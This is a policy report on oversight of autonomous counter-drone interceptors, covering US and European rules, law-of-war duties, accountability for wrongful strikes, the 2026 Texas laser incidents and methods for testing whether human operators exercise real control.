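The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if a person can override it, as with "operator-supervised" systems. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of aircraft counts as a specific group but a type of aircraft doesn't, so a system would remain semi-autonomous if ordered to attack the eight Shaheds now approaching from the north-east, but not if ordered to attack any Shahed.

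The table applies these definitions to designs that the Pentagon has not publicly classified.

| Arrangement | Likely category | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot steers by video until impact | Outside the directive, as a manually guided munition | No |
| The operator selects a track and the drone finds the target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The operator approves an attack on one formation | Semi-autonomous | No |
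| A battery at a staffed base attacks whatever meets its preset limits, and the operator has a veto | Operator-supervised autonomous | Not if the exemption for local defence applies |
| The same battery hunts drones far from any base | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| A drone in radio silence picks its own target | Autonomous | Yes |

MaXon's interceptor fits the second row. Under the directive, a weapon that finds its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the selected target will be in view. If the ground software has merged a Shahed and a helicopter into one track, those procedures have failed, but the system is still classified as semi-autonomous and no senior official has had to review it.

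Whether a system counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous also depends on how the armed forces intend to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons could attack autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of policy. Its example is Anduril's Altius drones, which the company has marketed with an operator "on the loop", although its chief executive says the operator makes the final call. If an interceptor requires confirmation only because of a software setting, a unit under pressure could turn the setting off. The directive forbids commanders to do this without approval, unless the new use is exempt from review.

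### Testing and senior review

The armed forces must test every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. For an interceptor, this would presumably mean tests with decoys, jamming and bad weather. Each weapon's screen must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show the system's status. The armed forces must also certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment.

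The weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request input from the operator. An interceptor that lost its link and attacked outside its permitted area would break this rule.

Software changes need further testing to make sure that safety features still work. This would apply to the automatic model updates that Scaleout describes. An army that wanted to update its interceptors every week for new Shahed variants would need a good test that it could run that often.

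The directive sets no maximum error rate. It makes one of the Pentagon's under secretaries responsible for minimum reliability thresholds. It also states that minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets.

Autonomous weapons outside the exemptions also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the forces start using them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. The officials check, among other things, whether the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to non-targets, and whether lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole review if there is an urgent military need, though Congress now has to be notified.

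Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems of autonomous weapons. The more immediate weakness is that the highest level of scrutiny may never apply to interceptors.

### Does an interceptor qualify for the exemption?

The directive exempts some defensive weapons from senior review. The wording suits a gun or missile launcher that protects a base or ship, and a drone that flies out to meet its target fits it only partly. To qualify, an interceptor system would have to meet all of these conditions:

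- It is operator-supervised, so that a person can end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A drone that flies in radio silence can't meet this condition. A drone with a working link may not meet it either if the operator has only a few seconds between seeing the target and impact.
- Its intended targets are materiel, meaning equipment rather than people. Attack drones qualify.
- It provides local defence against a "time-critical or saturation" attack. A mass raid is a saturation attack. A single Shahed that leaves the operator two minutes to decide might not be time-critical, and the directive doesn't define the term.
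- It protects an installation with people in it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board. The weapon doesn't have to be at the installation if it belongs to a networked defence.

The last condition helps free-flying interceptors, because the launcher can stand some distance from the base. But the directive doesn't specify how far from the base a defence still counts as "local". An interceptor that meets a Shahed 5 km from an air base probably qualifies. One that chases it for 30 km across farmland, or protects a whole city, is much harder to fit within the directive's wording. A separate exemption covers the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

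A system exempt from senior review must still meet the duties on testing, training, legal review and human judgment. It also needs a documented reason for the exemption, before development and again before use. The exemption is reasonable for attacks that arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. But the operators of these systems have the least time to correct a mistake, so without senior review the quality of the ordinary tests matters even more.

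### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a revised text by early December. It must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, but it doesn't have to publish the notice, so an unpublished revision is possible. The 2023 version is the latest public one.

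A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the dangers of a hasty revision. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American or allied troops and on civilians in countries that host them. He also feared that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack so that the host country would restrict American access to its bases. An enemy could try this with interceptors by sending a drone along a route that civilian helicopters use. Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and requested answers by 26 June. He had received none when he spoke to NOTUS, before that deadline.

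Michael Horowitz, who helped define meaningful human control in 2015 and later worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliable weapons but thought Congress should put the human role into law.

Other Pentagon orders also add pressure to move faster. Under an October 2026 memorandum, officials must treat delays in approving counter-drone systems as an operational risk. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026). This rule eliminates only redundant reviews if officials count a new version of the recognition software as a material change.

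Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that officials must also record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone systems as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a Pentagon task force. Vincent mentions no equivalent entry for the risk of approving a system too soon. The orders concern these requests rather than individual attacks, but officials who must justify every refusal, and never an approval, will tend to approve.

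The Pentagon may also struggle to carry out the checks it already has. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials working on ten military AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Not all the projects were weapons, and some were at an early stage. But without monitoring, nobody would know if an interceptor's error rate changed with the season or the enemy's tactics.

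### What Congress may add

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the 2027 defence bill in June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a framework that would put the directive's review process and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The draft would go further than the directive by requiring systems to allow supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

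Read strictly, the requirement for a way to intervene would rule out interceptors that accept no commands after launch, unless being able to cancel before launch satisfies it. The record-keeping rule may in effect require interceptors to send back their images before impact.

The committee also wants a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Studies of air-defence accidents lack records of mistakes that were caught, and the register could supply them. Researchers would still need a count of ordinary attacks for comparison.

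According to NOTUS, the draft does not specify what human judgment would involve. The Pentagon's test office, which would check the systems, could lose two-thirds of its budget under a proposed cut.

The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would have the directive cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive might then apply to some of the fusion software that CSIS wants to count as a weapon.

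Neither version appears to have become law by early December. The Senate draft, whose final passage was uncertain in July, would also create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. A Pentagon memo of 30 November still included plans in case Congress didn't pass legislation for such a command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

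### The UN talks and European policies

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. About 30 of them want a ban, along with 165 non-governmental organisations. The United States doesn't support one and argues that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. The talks require consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Russia has long opposed a binding treaty.

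The UN had hoped for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security wrote in July that the talks had made modest progress but had not reached their main goals, partly because governments disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. The expert group's phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is as flexible as the American wording and does not specify whether a commander's preset limits would be enough.

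In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed more specific rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the others to military objects, for a restricted time and area, in places without civilians. An interceptor easily meets the condition about targets. But a battery that launches by itself over a city would fail the condition about civilians, even though it's there to protect them. This is a serious problem for any treaty that treats defensive and offensive weapons alike.

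Some European policies accept preset limits more openly than the US directive does. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, that involvement could be real-time supervision or limits in the system's settings. In 2021, France's defence ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partly autonomous ones under human command. Under either policy, a battery with strict preset limits could be acceptable without an operator approving each launch.

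### An interception over a city under the law of war

The law of war applies in an armed conflict, whatever a country's own policy. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds Ukraine and Russia, sets out its main duties. The United States is not a party but accepts many of the same duties.

Distinction means attacking only military targets. The Shahed is one, and so is a foam decoy, because it is enemy military equipment, but a civilian air ambulance is not. The rule does not protect the defenders' own forces, so hitting one of their own military rescue helicopters would not break it. Gallego's worry about friendly fire therefore has to be addressed through rules of engagement, testing and coordination.

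The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Stopping a warhead on its way to a power station is a large advantage that would usually justify some risk from falling debris. Destroying a known decoy above a crowded market is much harder to justify. Lawyers disagree about how far this rule protects a country's own residents from its own air defence, because the treaty defines attacks as violence "against the adversary". But the treaty separately requires governments to protect civilians under their control from the dangers of military operations, as far as feasible.

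The duty of precaution bears most directly on the operator's role. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm low. What is feasible depends on the time and information available. An operator with two minutes and a camera should check the image to verify the target. If a Shahed drone is still far enough from the power station it is approaching, the operator should also consider waiting until it has passed any houses below, so that the wreckage doesn't fall on them. Nobody can expect the same of an operator who has ten seconds.

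The treaty also requires people to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Weapons that can't be recalled, such as artillery shells, can still be lawful. But if an interceptor can't be recalled, people can only prevent a mistaken attack by checking the target before launch.

These duties fall on people, but the treaty doesn't explicitly require a person to approve each shot. If a battery launches by itself, the commander who authorised it to do so has decided on its attacks and must take the precautions in advance. Some precautions can be preset limits, such as areas over which interceptors may not strike. It is harder to preset a judgment about whether stopping a particular decoy justifies the danger to people in a particular market. The commander could forbid all strikes above the market, which would protect shoppers from debris but leave a gap in the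 defences.

### Who answers for a wrong attack

If an interceptor hits an air ambulance, the person most at fault depends on why it happened:

- If the operator had time and a clear picture but approved the attack without looking, the operator is at fault.
- If the commander gave one operator ten tracks a minute to review, or allowed automatic launches without arranging for the ambulance service to call, the commander is.
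- If the manufacturer knew from tests that its software mistook helicopters for Shaheds and kept quiet, the manufacturer is.
- If officials bought a screen that shows only the software's label, they share the responsibility for whatever the operator couldn't see.

Madeleine Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone", predicts that blame will fall on the operator rather than be shared. Designers, managers and operators each have some control over an automated system, but an accident draws attention to the person nearest the controls, who had formal authority but often little real influence. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisations behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand in a confusing situation that they had little practice in handling.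 An interceptor operator who presses "approve" 300 times a night is in a similar position.

Air-defence accidents support this only in part. After Iran shot down Flight 752, an Iranian court gave the commander of the Tor-M1 vehicle the heaviest of ten sentences. But the inquiries into the Tornado shootdown did not blame the Patriot crew. Sometimes a court holds nobody liable. Relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and the companies that made the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court dismissed the case because American law bars claims arising from combat. The United States later paid the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

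A common reply to Elish is that commanders already answer for what their units do, whether a soldier or a machine does it. The Pentagon official NOTUS quoted put the responsibility on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This works as a rule of military discipline, because an army can remove a commander who set careless limits even if every operator followed the procedure.

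Command responsibility covers much less as criminal law. It applies when commanders knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to act. A drone can't commit a crime, and an operator who honestly mistakes an air ambulance for a Shahed probably hasn't committed one either, so the commander may have had no crime to prevent. Prosecutors could still charge a commander directly for a reckless decision, but they would have to show what the commander knew.

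Just Security describes a related problem in which a commander approves an attack on a formation of tanks that has scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks and strike unlawfully, it's unclear whether the commander is responsible. A formation of Shaheds can also scatter, and an interceptor searching for one of them may find something else.

The state is the easiest party to hold responsible under international law, because it answers for the acts of its armed forces no matter who made the mistake. This can bring victims compensation, but it puts little pressure on the people who set the software's threshold or decided how many operators worked a shift.

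Manufacturers are well protected from liability in American courts. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military contractor generally isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers that only the contractor knew of. The last condition gives manufacturers a reason to disclose their test results. If a commander receives a manufacturer's warning that the software sometimes accepts helicopters as targets before the battery is switched on, the commander can no longer claim that nobody knew of the risk.

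## Police and domestic base defence

A Ukrainian operator who correctly identifies a Shahed has mostly settled whether to attack it, because a Shahed is a lawful target wherever it flies. A police officer who correctly identifies a quadcopter over a stadium still has to judge what its pilot is doing. The pilot may be filming the match, inspecting a roof or delivering a grenade, and the quadcopter can look much the same on the screen in all three cases. Because the country is at peace, the officer also has to justify force against this particular drone, with spectators underneath it and perhaps an airliner a few kilometres away.

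### Almost every unknown drone is harmless

The Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), a Washington think tank, published *A Clear and Present Danger* in September 2026. The report drew on questionnaires from 269 law enforcement agencies and a May meeting of police chiefs, federal officials and companies. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Drones and Police Warnings* (2026), it gave figures of about 23,000 illegal drone flights a month in New York City and 2,800 incursions around National Football League stadiums in the 2025 season.

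PERF's *American police leaders discuss the threat of malicious drones* (2026), the forum's account of the May meeting, gives the New York figure as a monthly figure for June and July 2025. People probably fly fewer drones in winter, so multiplying it by twelve would exaggerate the annual total. New York also bans most take-offs and landings without a permit, so an illegal flight there could be a tourist's, filming the skyline from a park, as well as a smuggler's.

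Micheal Torphy, an FBI official who works on drones, told the meeting that about 99.5 percent of the people his colleagues encounter are "careless and clueless". If the same share applied to New York's flights, the other 0.5 percent would come to 115 a month, or about four a day. Few of those would be attacks, since people also use drones to smuggle drugs into prisons or spy on neighbours. But the FBI presumably encounters careless pilots more easily than those who hide, so the true share of deliberate offenders could be higher.

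During the World Cup, federal and local authorities seized more than 700 drones near stadiums and fan events in the 11 American host cities. PERF found no reports that anyone had turned one into a weapon. New York's police had seized nearly 100 by early July, according to *NYPD Seizes Nearly 100 Drones During World Cup Security Push* (2026).

PERF argues that one attack could be terrible. Sean Patterson, the University of Tennessee's police chief, said the stadium's software failed to detect a drone that hovered over the field during a sold-out concert in 2026, and that he could not have evacuated 80,000 people. If 0.5 percent of unknown drones were hostile, missing a hostile drone would have to be at least about 200 times as bad as bringing down a harmless one for attacking them all to do less expected harm than ignoring them. A grenade in a packed stand could be that bad, so the small share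 of hostile drones doesn't rule out force. But police usually have better options than either attacking or ignoring the drone.

### Finding the pilot first

Finding the pilot is usually the least harmful way to end an illegal flight. *Drones for Them Not Us* (ACLU, 2026) has a reason to stress this, since the ACLU opposes broad restrictions on flying, but security officials describe the same practice. Cathy Lanier, the NFL's head of security, told the PERF meeting that a stadium camera automatically turns towards each detected drone while police teams outside go after the operator. Brigadier General Matthew Ross, director of JIATF-401, the Pentagon's task force on small drones, told the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point that his people had caught a pilot on a military base this way within the previous 24 hours.

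Ground teams and warnings also give the interceptor operator new information. If they ended 95 percent of harmless flights but only 10 percent of hostile ones, the hostile share of the drones still flying would rise from 0.5 to about 8 percent. An operator waiting to approve an interception should therefore know whether anyone has found the pilot, which a radar track can't show.

Tracing the pilot works badly against a skilled attacker. Most registered drones must broadcast an identification signal called Remote ID, but an attacker can switch it off. A drone guided by software or a fibre-optic cable may have no radio signal to trace. Ground teams also take minutes to reach a pilot, while a quadcopter detected a kilometre away may leave the defending operator only ten seconds to respond.

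American law on police use of force against people offers a rough guide to how courts might judge a wrong interception. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court told judges to ask whether a reasonable officer at the scene would have used the force, considering the seriousness of the crime and whether the suspect posed an immediate threat. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), it added that they must consider the events leading up to the force as well as the final moment. If an interceptor fell on a spectator, a court taking this approach could ask why the officer had only ten seconds to decide and no information except a label.

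Preset limits are also less useful to police than to an army. An army can permit attacks on all Shaheds, but police can't sensibly do the same for a popular model of camera drone. Limits on area and time work somewhat better, because hardly anybody has a good reason to fly over a full stadium during a game. But a hobbyist who didn't know about the game would fall within those limits just as an attacker would.

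### Who may stop a drone in the United States

Destroying or jamming a drone can break federal laws on aircraft and communications, even for police. Congress exempted the Justice and Homeland Security departments in 2018, but only to protect certain sites. The SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defence authorization act for 2026, lets both departments act wherever necessary to enforce the law or protect the public. It also gives a similar power to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison services whose officers have the right training.

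An interim rule sets out the details for these local agencies. It took effect on 1 July 2026 and was open for public comment until 4 September, according to HSToday's *DOJ, DHS Set Counter-Drone Rules for State and Local Agencies*. The procedure below follows the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026):

1. Officers obtain a certificate. An online course is enough to detect and track drones or warn their operators. Anyone who wants to seize, disable or destroy a drone must take a two-week residential course at an FBI centre in Alabama, or a shorter one for prison staff. Contractors can't qualify.
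2. A designated official signs a plan for the event, including an assessment of the risks. A prison or power station can have a standing plan for up to a year.
3. The agency notifies the FBI's training centre before the operation.
4. Before acting, the certified officers must determine from the "totality of the circumstances" that the drone is a credible threat. What they do must be proportionate to that threat.
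5. The agency tells the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages civilian air traffic, within five minutes of activating a system that can stop drones.
6. It reports what happened, including any unintended consequences, within 48 hours.

The fourth step in effect requires an officer to confirm that the particular drone is a threat before a battery launches at it, even if the drone is inside the battery's preset limits. The police rule is therefore stricter on this point than Directive 3000.09, under which a commander's preset limits may be enough. However, the published summary does not require the officer to have evidence from outside the software that labelled the drone.

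The term "credible threat" is open to interpretation. Otenli's opinion piece *Arming local police with drones* (2026) asks whether a quadcopter over a parking lot is hostile. An officer could reasonably answer no if the lot were empty and yes if it were full of people leaving a match, even though the drone and its label would be the same.

The FAA's five-minute notice helps controllers keep aircraft away from a continuing operation, but it comes too late to prevent the first mistake. An airliner approaching at 250 km/h covers about 21 km in five minutes. Police need to know about nearby aircraft before they launch, so advance planning matters more than the notice. The problem is probably growing in New York, where ABC7 New York's *7 On Your Side investigates increase in drone sightings near NYC airports* (2026) reported more drones in restricted airspace.

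Few local officers can use the new powers yet. The FBI centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies by 1 July, in classes of at most 16. If it ran full classes back to back, it would train 416 officers a year. New York's police department worked alongside federal agencies during the World Cup, but planned to use its new power at the US Open tennis tournament in August. Its commissioner, Jessica Tisch, called the US Open operation the first independent one by any state or local agency (Kost, 2026, *NYPD says it will shoot down unauthorized drones over US Open*).

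### The Pentagon's guidance for bases at home

The military has a separate legal power to stop drones that threaten designated sites in the United States. Pete Hegseth signed new guidance on using it on 8 December 2025, and the Pentagon announced the guidance in January 2026. Commanders could previously act only against drones inside the base's fence line. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon expands counter-drone authorities beyond ‘fence line’* reported that they can now act further out, though the guidance doesn't specify how far. The Army expects them to coordinate any action beyond the fence.

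According to *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland*, from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), the guidance also widens the definition of a threat to explicitly include unauthorised surveillance of a designated site. Commanders use the "totality of circumstances" to decide whether a drone is a threat. The guidance lets certified contractors operate the equipment, but the police rule does not.

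In its fact sheet *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, the Department of War says it "intentionally did not provide overly prescriptive engagement criteria" for deciding when to attack a drone, because it trusts commanders and wants them to have flexibility. It told them to write procedures for their own bases within 60 days.

There are good reasons for this. About ten separate memoranda had governed the subject before, and Ross told West Point's researchers that people in operations centres had been unclear about what they were allowed to do. Bases also differ in size, shape and security staff, so a rule that suits a remote missile range could be dangerous beside a city airport. In the U.S. Army's *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Matt Ross, Joint Interagency Task Force-401 Commander* (2025), Ross said operators "just don't have time to go up to a higher level for approval". Reported incursions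 over US bases rose from 230 in the year to September 2024 to about 420 in roughly the same period a year later.

The guidance is clearer about who may act than about how much evidence they need. Suppose an operator's screen shows a quadcopter hovering 400 m outside the fence, labelled "threat". A local procedure might require a camera picture, a check against approved flights and an attempt to warn the pilot. An operator following it can refuse to attack if the evidence for the label is incomplete. If the operator has only the "totality of circumstances" to go on, and the label is the main circumstance on the screen, the operator has no standard to check the label against.

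The surveillance rule makes this harder. Sensors can show that a drone has a camera, as nearly all hobby drones do, but not whether its pilot is interested in the base or something else nearby. The ACLU report criticizes many officials for treating the threat of being photographed like the threat of violence. The two call for very different responses, since a drone that is only filming gives the operator time to send somebody to find the pilot.

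The lack of a standard also makes mistakes harder to investigate. Investigators can check whether an operator followed a list, but showing that someone misjudged the totality of the circumstances is much harder. This could protect a careless operator, or let superiors blame a careful one in hindsight. Detailed criteria can fail too, as the Patriot's did when a landing jet matched them, and an attacker who learns the criteria can avoid meeting them. A base could reduce both problems by fixing the minimum evidence for an attack and leaving the commander free to ask for more. The fact sheet doesn't mention any minimum that local procedures must contain.

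### The Texas laser incidents

Two months after Hegseth signed the guidance, government lasers were involved in two mistakes near the Texas border within about two weeks. Neither laser was an interceptor drone, but people decided to fire both times, so the incidents show how a human decision can go wrong when agencies don't share information.

| | First firing, about 9 February 2026 | Second firing, 25 February 2026 |
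|---|---|---|
| Who fired | Border officers, using a laser with the Pentagon's permission | The US military |
| What they believed | A Mexican cartel's drone | A "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace |
| What it was | A party balloon, by several accounts | A border agency drone |
| What was missing | The FAA's agreement to the use of the laser | Apparently, a reliable way to recognise the other agency's drone |
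| Effect on air traffic | El Paso's airspace closed for some hours | A smaller closure that didn't affect commercial flights |

#### The first firing

The FAA and the Pentagon had planned to discuss the laser's risks to aircraft on 20 February, but the Army went ahead without the FAA's approval, DW reported. An encyclopedia article, *2026 Texas and New Mexico airspace closures*, cites a newspaper's account of documents in which a senior FAA lawyer repeatedly warned officials that the agency would close the airspace unless the uncoordinated tests stopped. After the balloon incident, the Pentagon told the FAA that the tests would continue.

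*Pentagon let CBP use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace* (Kim, Finley and colleagues, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection use the laser. An official gave the same account in an NPR report published by Michigan Public (2026). That official and a source for ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) described the object as a balloon, while Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the laser hit nothing.

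Late on 10 February the FAA announced a ten-day closure of the airspace, then lifted it within hours. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy attributed the closure to a cartel drone and wrote that "the threat has been neutralized". The anonymous officials' accounts contradict this, so the first public explanation may have described an attacker that was never there, as in the Vincennes case.

The officers had some reason to think the object was a drone. Officials had told Congress that sensors detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 m of the border in the last six months of 2024, about 150 a day. People who see drones all day tend to mistake other small, slow objects for drones. No public account covers which sensors the officers used or whether they had a camera picture. A simple check would have been to compare the object's movement with the wind, since a drone, unlike a balloon, doesn't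 usually drift with it.

#### The second firing

Funk and Toropin (2026), in *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say*, place the second incident near Fort Hancock, about 80 km southeast of El Paso. Even a perfect camera picture might not have helped, because the object really was a drone and the military needed to know whose it was. The Pentagon's guidance already authorised agencies to share tracks and sensor data, but permission to share doesn't ensure that the right operators receive a friendly drone's track in time.

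The military must formally notify the FAA whenever it acts against a drone in US airspace. That duty protects other aircraft but doesn't prevent this type of mistake, since the FAA doesn't necessarily know where every border patrol drone is. A direct line between the two operations centres, or a shared display of both agencies' flights, would have been a better safeguard.

#### What the agencies changed

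In March the Pentagon and the FAA agreed to test the lasers together in New Mexico (Ding 2026, *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*). Three months later Gabe Vasquez, a congressman from the state, was still seeking a report on the El Paso closure (Lopez 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*).

The lasers were back in use by September. CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%* cites military officials as saying that one laser had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks, while the number of drones probing the border fell by 75 percent. The cartels may have given up those flights or moved them elsewhere. In October the Transportation Department set up a no-drone zone along the border in coordination with the Pentagon and Homeland Security, according to Wilkinson's *DOT sets up no-drone zone along southern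 border* (2026). Keeping hobbyists away makes it more likely that an unknown drone is hostile, but it does not protect the government's own drones, which still have to fly there.

### European police and the EU AI Act

In October 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill to let the federal police stop drones by jamming them, using lasers or shooting them down. German police law already requires officers to choose whichever effective measure is likely to do the least harm, and to avoid harm out of proportion to the result. An officer who could safely wait for a colleague to reach the pilot would therefore struggle to justify using an interceptor. The American interim rule also requires proportionality, but its published summary doesn't mention a duty to choose the least harmful measure.

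Under European human rights law, courts also examine the conduct of people other than the person who used force. In *McCann and Others v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights considered the shooting of three IRA members by British soldiers in Gibraltar. Officials had told the soldiers that the suspects could set off a car bomb by remote control, but the suspects were unarmed and had no detonator. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed what they had been told. It still found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong.

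The case closely resembles one in which an officer relies on a machine's label and the interception endangers people on the ground. An officer who honestly trusted a wrong label might not be blamed, but the state might be if it had bought a system that presented labels as certain and left no time to check them. However, the case involved deliberate killing, so a court might treat harm from falling debris differently.

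#### Would Article 14 cover an interceptor?

The EU's AI Act comes closer to describing the operator's problem than any American rule cited here. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls "automation bias". Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

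Making operators aware of automation bias is a modest goal. In Skitka's second experiment, students who had learned about this bias still followed more than 40 percent of the computer's wrong recommendations. The power to disregard the system's output is more useful, provided the operator has some reason to doubt it.

The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover an army's interceptor. It doesn't exclude ordinary police work, but Article 14 applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and a police interceptor probably isn't one. The Act's list of high-risk uses in law enforcement covers tools that assess people or evidence, such as lie detectors and software that predicts reoffending. It doesn't mention aircraft, weapons or software that recognises drones.

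The two other routes are unpromising. The AI Act refers to EU aviation safety law, but that law generally excludes aircraft on police duty, and the Act's requirements apply to aviation products only indirectly. The Act also treats safety components of the electricity supply as high-risk, and a lawyer could argue that an interceptor guarding a power station is one. The same interceptor above a stadium would not qualify, even though a mistake there could hurt far more people.

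The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in the Act. Because of this uncertain timing, a police force that wants Article 14's protections for its operators would do better to write them into the purchase contract than to rely on the Act.

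### What police use today

None of the police forces described here is known to use an interceptor that attacks without a person's confirmation, but this is weak evidence that no police force uses one. American agencies may only use equipment on an official list. According to FCC (2026), that list is on an FBI portal for law enforcement, so the public can't easily check whether it includes interceptors or what they are allowed to do on their own.

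Police usually detect the drone by radio or radar, look at it with a camera and send officers to the pilot. If that fails, they may be able to jam the drone's radio link or take over its controls and land it. CTIA, the mobile phone industry's trade association, has asked US communications regulators to reconsider a July ruling on jamming by local police, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). If this legal challenge succeeds, or attackers switch to drones without radio links, police will have more reason to buy interceptors.

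The military is already developing interceptor drones suitable for police and domestic bases. Ross said that interceptors around American infrastructure would probably not carry explosives, because of the danger to bystanders. His task force has tested two small models, Bumblebee V1 and V2, which have automatic target recognition and software that helps with the final attack. He didn't say whether a person has to confirm the strike. The task force also runs a marketplace where police and other agencies can find equipment that the military has tested, so such a drone could reach a police force fairly quickly.

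Ross sees Bumblebee's software-based automation as an advantage because a buyer can load an update a year later and have a more capable drone. The official list for police identifies approved systems by make and model, with restrictions on how to operate them. Those restrictions would need to name the software version to cover such updates, as would a commander's preset limits.

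## How to test whether an operator's control is real

An official list can name the approved make, model and software version of an interceptor, but it doesn't show whether the person who confirms the strike adds anything to the decision. The rate at which operators approve the software's proposals is nearly useless as a test of this. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 attacks and 990 are correct. An operator who approves everything has an approval rate of 100 percent, and one who judges every proposal correctly has a rate of 99 percent. An operator who refuses ten attacks at random also has a rate of 99 percent, but will probably catch none of the ten errors.

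These operators differ in the share of the ten errors that each one catches. The catch rate isn't enough by itself, because an operator who refuses every attack catches all ten errors but lets 990 hostile drones through. An operator who catches seven errors but wrongly refuses 20 correct attacks does better than the software alone only if hitting a harmless object is at least about three times as bad as missing a hostile drone.

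Ten errors are also too few to judge an operator by, since one who catches seven could have a true catch rate anywhere between about 35 and 93 percent. In real operations, some errors never come to light because nobody may ever learn what an interceptor hit. Testers can avoid this problem by inserting the errors themselves, so that they know where all of them are.

### Inserting errors into exercises

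Airports have tested people this way for years. Many X-ray machines project pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags and record whether the screener reports them. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million of these fake threats, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more fakes also caught more of the real prohibited items that auditors tried to smuggle past them. But screeners caught only 79 percent of the real items, a smaller share than of the fakes, perhaps because some fakes look artificial. A similar test would probably overstate how well an interceptor crew performs, too.

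For interceptors, most of the inserted errors would be harmless objects with a hostile label. Testers could take recordings of helicopters, light aircraft and friendly drones, label them "Shahed" and mix them with recordings of real Shaheds. They could also label a few Shaheds as birds. The crew shouldn't know when errors will come or how many to expect, and the workload should match a real shift, including the quiet hours and the radio calls.

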